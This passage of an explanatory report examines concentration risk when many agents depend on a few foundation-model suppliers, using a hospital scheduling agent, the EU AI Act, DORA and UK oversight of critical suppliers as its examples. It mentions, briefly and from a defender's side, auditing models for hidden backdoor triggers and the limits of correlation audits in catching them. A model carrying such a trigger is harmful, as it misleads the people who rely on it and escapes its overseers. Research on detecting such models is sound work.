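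The firm also has to decide when to switch. On 3 September Anthropic reported "elevated errors", so some requests to Claude would still have gone through. An agent might add an appointment to the calendar, then lose its connection to the model before texting the patient. If the second model started the task again, it could book the patient twice. The agent software should therefore keep a record of completed actions and give it to whichever model takes over. Someone should also decide when to switch back. Agents that Cosmic had moved to Opus 4.8 stayed there after Fable 5 returned, unless their owners changed the setting.

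A fallback that works in one kind of emergency may fail in another. Opus 4.8 was a good substitute in June, when the government's order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 3 September it failed along with the newer models and was one of the last two to recover. A second supplier with separate infrastructure would have helped both times, provided it had capacity for the extra traffic, which a firm can reserve in advance.

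An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers is the most independent option, though somebody has to maintain it. It doesn't have to match the best hosted models if it only needs to handle routine appointments for a few hours. Cornelißen thinks three hours of downtime do not justify rebuilding a system, and recommends first working out which tasks stop when the model does.

For a short outage, the hospital's best fallback may be its clerks, who can take bookings by telephone even if every model is down. At five minutes a call, 200 bookings a day would take nearly 17 hours of staff time. The hospital could probably manage that for one afternoon, but might struggle to do it for nearly three weeks, as long as Fable 5 was unavailable.

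## Who should check the shared model?

The firm behind the scheduling agent can prepare for its model's failure, but it can't see most of the possible causes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided along the supply chain. The supplier knows some of the model's limitations but not how hospitals will use it. The scheduling firm adapts the model to the setting where harm can happen, but such firms are often smaller and less technically capable than the supplier. The hospital best understands what a wrong booking could do to a patient, but it may never hear of a fault the supplier has already found.

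A warning may not reach the hospital because the supplier keeps it confidential, because nobody knows about the risk, or because the risk appears only when parts from different companies work together. Reed and colleagues would keep the user mainly responsible but give each of the other companies a share of the responsibility based on what it knows and controls. Microsoft, which sells AI services to many such users, funded the research.

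Regulators can supervise the supplier, supervise each user, or monitor the whole population of systems.

### Supervising the supplier

The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on suppliers of foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. A supplier must keep technical documentation for regulators, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.

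The supplier must also give companies that plan to build on the model enough information to have a good understanding of what it can and can't do. This information covers the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, how to connect the model to other software, and the type and origin of the training data. The supplier must keep the information up to date but may protect its trade secrets. Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

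The scheduling firm could learn from these documents whether the model accepts a ten-page referral letter, and perhaps that it is weak in Polish. The firm might not learn the error rate on dates in clinical letters, and the Act sets no notice period for changes to a model. The documents therefore give the firm less than a carmaker gets from the developer of a reusable part.

The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Downloaded copies have no registered users, so this count may miss some widely used open-weight models.

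The supplier of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that can spread along the supply chain, which is close to what critics of monoculture fear. But each supplier examines only its own model, and none has to check whether rivals' models make the same mistakes.

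| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

In the United States, supervision of suppliers depends mainly on promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

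The six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have to settle the standards.

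With enough access, an auditor could collect evidence the scheduling firm can't. The auditor could search the training records for signs of a hidden trigger, check that the version in service is the one the supplier tested, and read the logs of past incidents. It is still unclear whether the audits will go this deep. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The scheduling firm benefits only if the supplier shares the findings or acts on them.

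Even a thorough audit of the supplier would miss a badly written prompt, a permission that lets the agent cancel operations, or an abbreviation that only one hospital uses.

### Supervising each user

Financial regulators have traditionally put the responsibility on the firm that uses a supplier. British banks and insurers must investigate their suppliers, manage the risks and plan for a supplier's failure. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that firms keep these duties even when regulators also oversee the supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has similar rules. Before signing a contract, a bank must consider whether it could replace the technology supplier. For important functions, it must also secure the right to inspect the supplier and have a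 plan for leaving.

These rules work well for finding problems in how one organisation uses a model. A supervisor can ask a bank to show that its fallback works or to explain why an agent has access to customers' accounts. According to 凤凰网, 80% of firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Most firms are therefore limiting what a faulty model could do on its own.

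They have more trouble examining the model itself. Wraight reports that 54% of the survey's respondents had difficulty applying their usual model checks to models they buy, and 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that outsiders provide or strongly influence. Critical dependencies on outside companies were a high or severe concern for 40%, a share expected to reach 63% within three years.

A bank can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't answer its questions, but it may have few alternatives. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that firms would struggle to find the money and staff to build foundation models themselves. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB concluded that many must either use the leading models or do without generative AI.

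A supervisor who checks users one at a time can also approve plans that fail together. Suppose 60 banks use supplier A, 20 equally large banks use supplier B, and all 60 of A's customers name B as their fallback. When one bank tests its fallback, B's traffic rises by 5% and everything works. But if A goes down, all 60 banks switch at once and B's traffic rises to four times its normal level, so the plan may fail for all of them even though each bank passed its test.

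### Overseeing critical suppliers

To deal with this problem, some financial regulators now oversee the suppliers on which many firms depend. Britain's critical third parties regime covers companies whose failure could disrupt much of the financial system at once. According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, a regulator normally recommends a company to the Treasury, which gives the company three months to respond. The Treasury then has up to three more months to decide whether the regime should cover it.

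The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the company jointly. They can demand information, assess its resilience, make and enforce rules for it, and require a review by an outside expert. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists the company's duties, which include rehearsing severe disruptions, assessing its own compliance, and reporting incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms.

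The first four companies came under the regime on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) names them as Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, bringing the total to nine.

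The nine companies the Treasury named in July do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop foundation models, but the Treasury designated their subsidiaries that sell cloud and other technology services. Oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, which the Treasury's announcement did not list. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the regulators can ask how Amazon would recover from a failed data centre, but the designation does not give them the power to ask how Anthropic tests a new version of Claude.

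DORA also lets EU supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers directly. They identify these suppliers from the contract registers that financial firms must keep, then examine each one's governance, risk management and resilience. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies and did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of the 19, including IBM and the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. As in Britain, some of the listed companies develop models, but supervisors chose them for their other services.

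Designating a specialist model developer would only partly fill the gap. The FCA states that British oversight is limited to the resilience of the services a company provides to financial firms. That oversight suits outages such as those of 3 September, but an agent that keeps running and misreads dates may never register as a disruption.

### What financial regulators have said

The Bank of England has become more explicit about the risk during 2026. In April, its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* told members of Parliament that its AI Consortium, a group of outside experts, was studying concentration risks from model providers. In June, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a workshop examined how reliance on the same technology might create common points of failure across firms.

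The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes a possible new channel of concentration risk if firms come to depend on a handful of AI suppliers to find and repair weaknesses in their software. This risk appears even in the most favourable of the Bank's three scenarios, in which defenders stay ahead of attackers. In another scenario, an attack or precautionary shutdown at a common supplier disrupts several institutions at once.

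The November 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* describes the process as already under way. It says advances in AI are making cyberattacks and operational failures a more prominent threat, and are tying the financial system together more closely through common technologies and providers. The Bank also points to recent incidents that show how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

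A year earlier, in a report on monitoring AI, the FSB (2025) had noted the same dependence of generative AI on a few suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud services and pretrained models. It proposed measuring how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily customers could switch. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, published in August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey asked authorities to support safe release of models and financial firms to ensure that their critical suppliers are resilient (FSB, 2026).

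Bailey is also the Governor of the Bank of England, so the two institutions' warnings are not entirely independent. The warnings concern cyberattacks and disruption more than the chance that models from different suppliers give the same wrong answer. The institutions also describe ways a failure could spread, but do not estimate how likely a failure is.

### Monitoring the whole population

No supplier or user can see how failures correlate across a population of systems. The July report asks whether regulators have the visibility, indicators and powers to monitor and contain the collective behaviour of AI systems. The FSB's 2025 report suggests that they don't yet have enough information, because limited data and a lack of transparency make dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to monitor.

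A correlation audit gives many systems the same tasks and counts how often they fail together. Suppose two agents each misread 100 of 10,000 letters. They could share all 100 errors or none, and would share about one if their errors were unrelated. Their average scores would be the same in every case, so the auditor needs each agent's answer to each letter. Kohli and other researchers already use such data to compare models, but an audit should test whole systems, because different prompts and safeguards can change which errors reach a patient.

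A dependency register records which model, supplier and cloud each important system uses. It has to include dependencies beyond the first contract. Suppose 40 software firms each serve 25 of a thousand hospitals. The concentration index for the firms is only 250, far below the level that regulators consider high. If 30 of those firms rent their models from one supplier and the other ten from a second, the index for suppliers is 6,250, and an outage at the larger supplier can stop the agents at 750 hospitals.

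The nearest existing equivalent is DORA's registers, in which financial firms must list their technology contracts and, for important functions, the main subcontractors behind them. These registers don't cover hospitals, and they record business relationships but not whether one model was trained on another's outputs. A complete register would help an attacker find the supplier whose failure would do the most damage, so regulators would have to keep it secure.

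Shared incident reporting can reveal a pattern when each user sees only one case. In the earlier example, a flaw spoils 1 booking in 100,000 and staff report 1 in 20 of those. If the flaw is in the larger supplier's model, a software firm with 25 hospitals will wait more than three years, on average, for its third report. A body that collects reports from all 750 hospitals on the same model will receive its third in about 40 days. The body can connect the reports only if each one names the model and its version, which the hospital may not know.

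| Tool | Data it needs | Who holds the data | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation audit | Each system's answer to each task, and the correct answers | Software firms and users | Hidden triggers, and harm that arises when agents affect one another |
| Dependency register | The model, version, supplier, cloud and fallback behind each system | Users know their own contracts, software firms know the model, and suppliers know the data centre and how they trained the model | Similar habits in models with no recorded connection |
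| Shared incident reports | The time, model version, harm and likely cause | Users see the harm, and suppliers have the technical logs | Errors that nobody notices |

Simulation could reveal some of the harm that arises when agents interact. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which will let central banks watch agents built on language models manage investments in an artificial market. Researchers could change the news, the models or the rules and see how the agents behave as a group, although the usefulness of the results would depend on how closely the simulation resembled a real market.

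Regulators' own models may also have the weaknesses they are looking for. Cambridge Judge Business School found that 65% of the financial regulators it surveyed use internal workflows built on external foundation models, and 48% use OpenAI's. If a regulator uses a model to sort incident reports, and that model misinterprets the same phrase as the model the reports describe, the regulator could miss the pattern. Having people read a random sample of the reports can reduce this risk.

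### Costs, certificates and foreign governments

Supervision can make a concentrated market more concentrated. Audits, like training, have largely fixed costs, so they would add to the advantage large suppliers already have. Britain's regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Charging every supplier the same amount would burden smaller suppliers more than charging in proportion to revenue.

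Thresholds can limit this effect. The EU reserves its extra duties for models with systemic risk, and the British government expects to designate only a small number of companies. But a threshold can also exclude important suppliers. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, points out that the Bank of England also expects resilience from important technology providers that the Treasury has not designated.

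A certificate can do harm if buyers stop testing because of it. Suppose 10% of new model versions contain a flaw that makes the scheduling agent misread dates. The supplier's auditor, who checks for many kinds of problem, catches 30% of such flaws, and the hospital's own tests catch 80%. The results below assume that the two sets of checks work independently.

| Checks on each new version | Versions that reach patients with the flaw |
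|---|---|
| Hospital's tests only | 2% |
| Audit and hospital's tests | 1.4% |
| Audit only | 7% |

The audit helps a hospital that keeps testing, but a hospital that relies on the certificate alone is worse off than it was before the audit. Finance faces the same danger, since most firms in the British survey already relied on their vendors' assurances. The FCA stresses that designating a supplier does not mean authorising it. If the six companies in the White House accord hire the same few auditors, those auditors will also miss the same kinds of problems at all six.

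Supervising a supplier can also give one government power over a model that people in other countries use. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 is the clearest case so far, but other governments have or want such powers. The AI Act lets the European Commission ask a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an article in the opinion magazine UnHerd, describes a proposed clause that would let the British government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

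Patients in a hospital abroad have no vote in the country that gives such an order, and that country's regulator has no duty to consider them. Suppliers could also face conflicting demands if, for example, one country ordered them to hand over details of a flaw and another ordered them to keep those details secret. British and EU regulators have signed an agreement to share information and coordinate their oversight of critical suppliers. A similar agreement on foundation models could require governments to warn one another before restricting a model and to allow time for essential services to switch. Governments would probably insist on an exception for national security.
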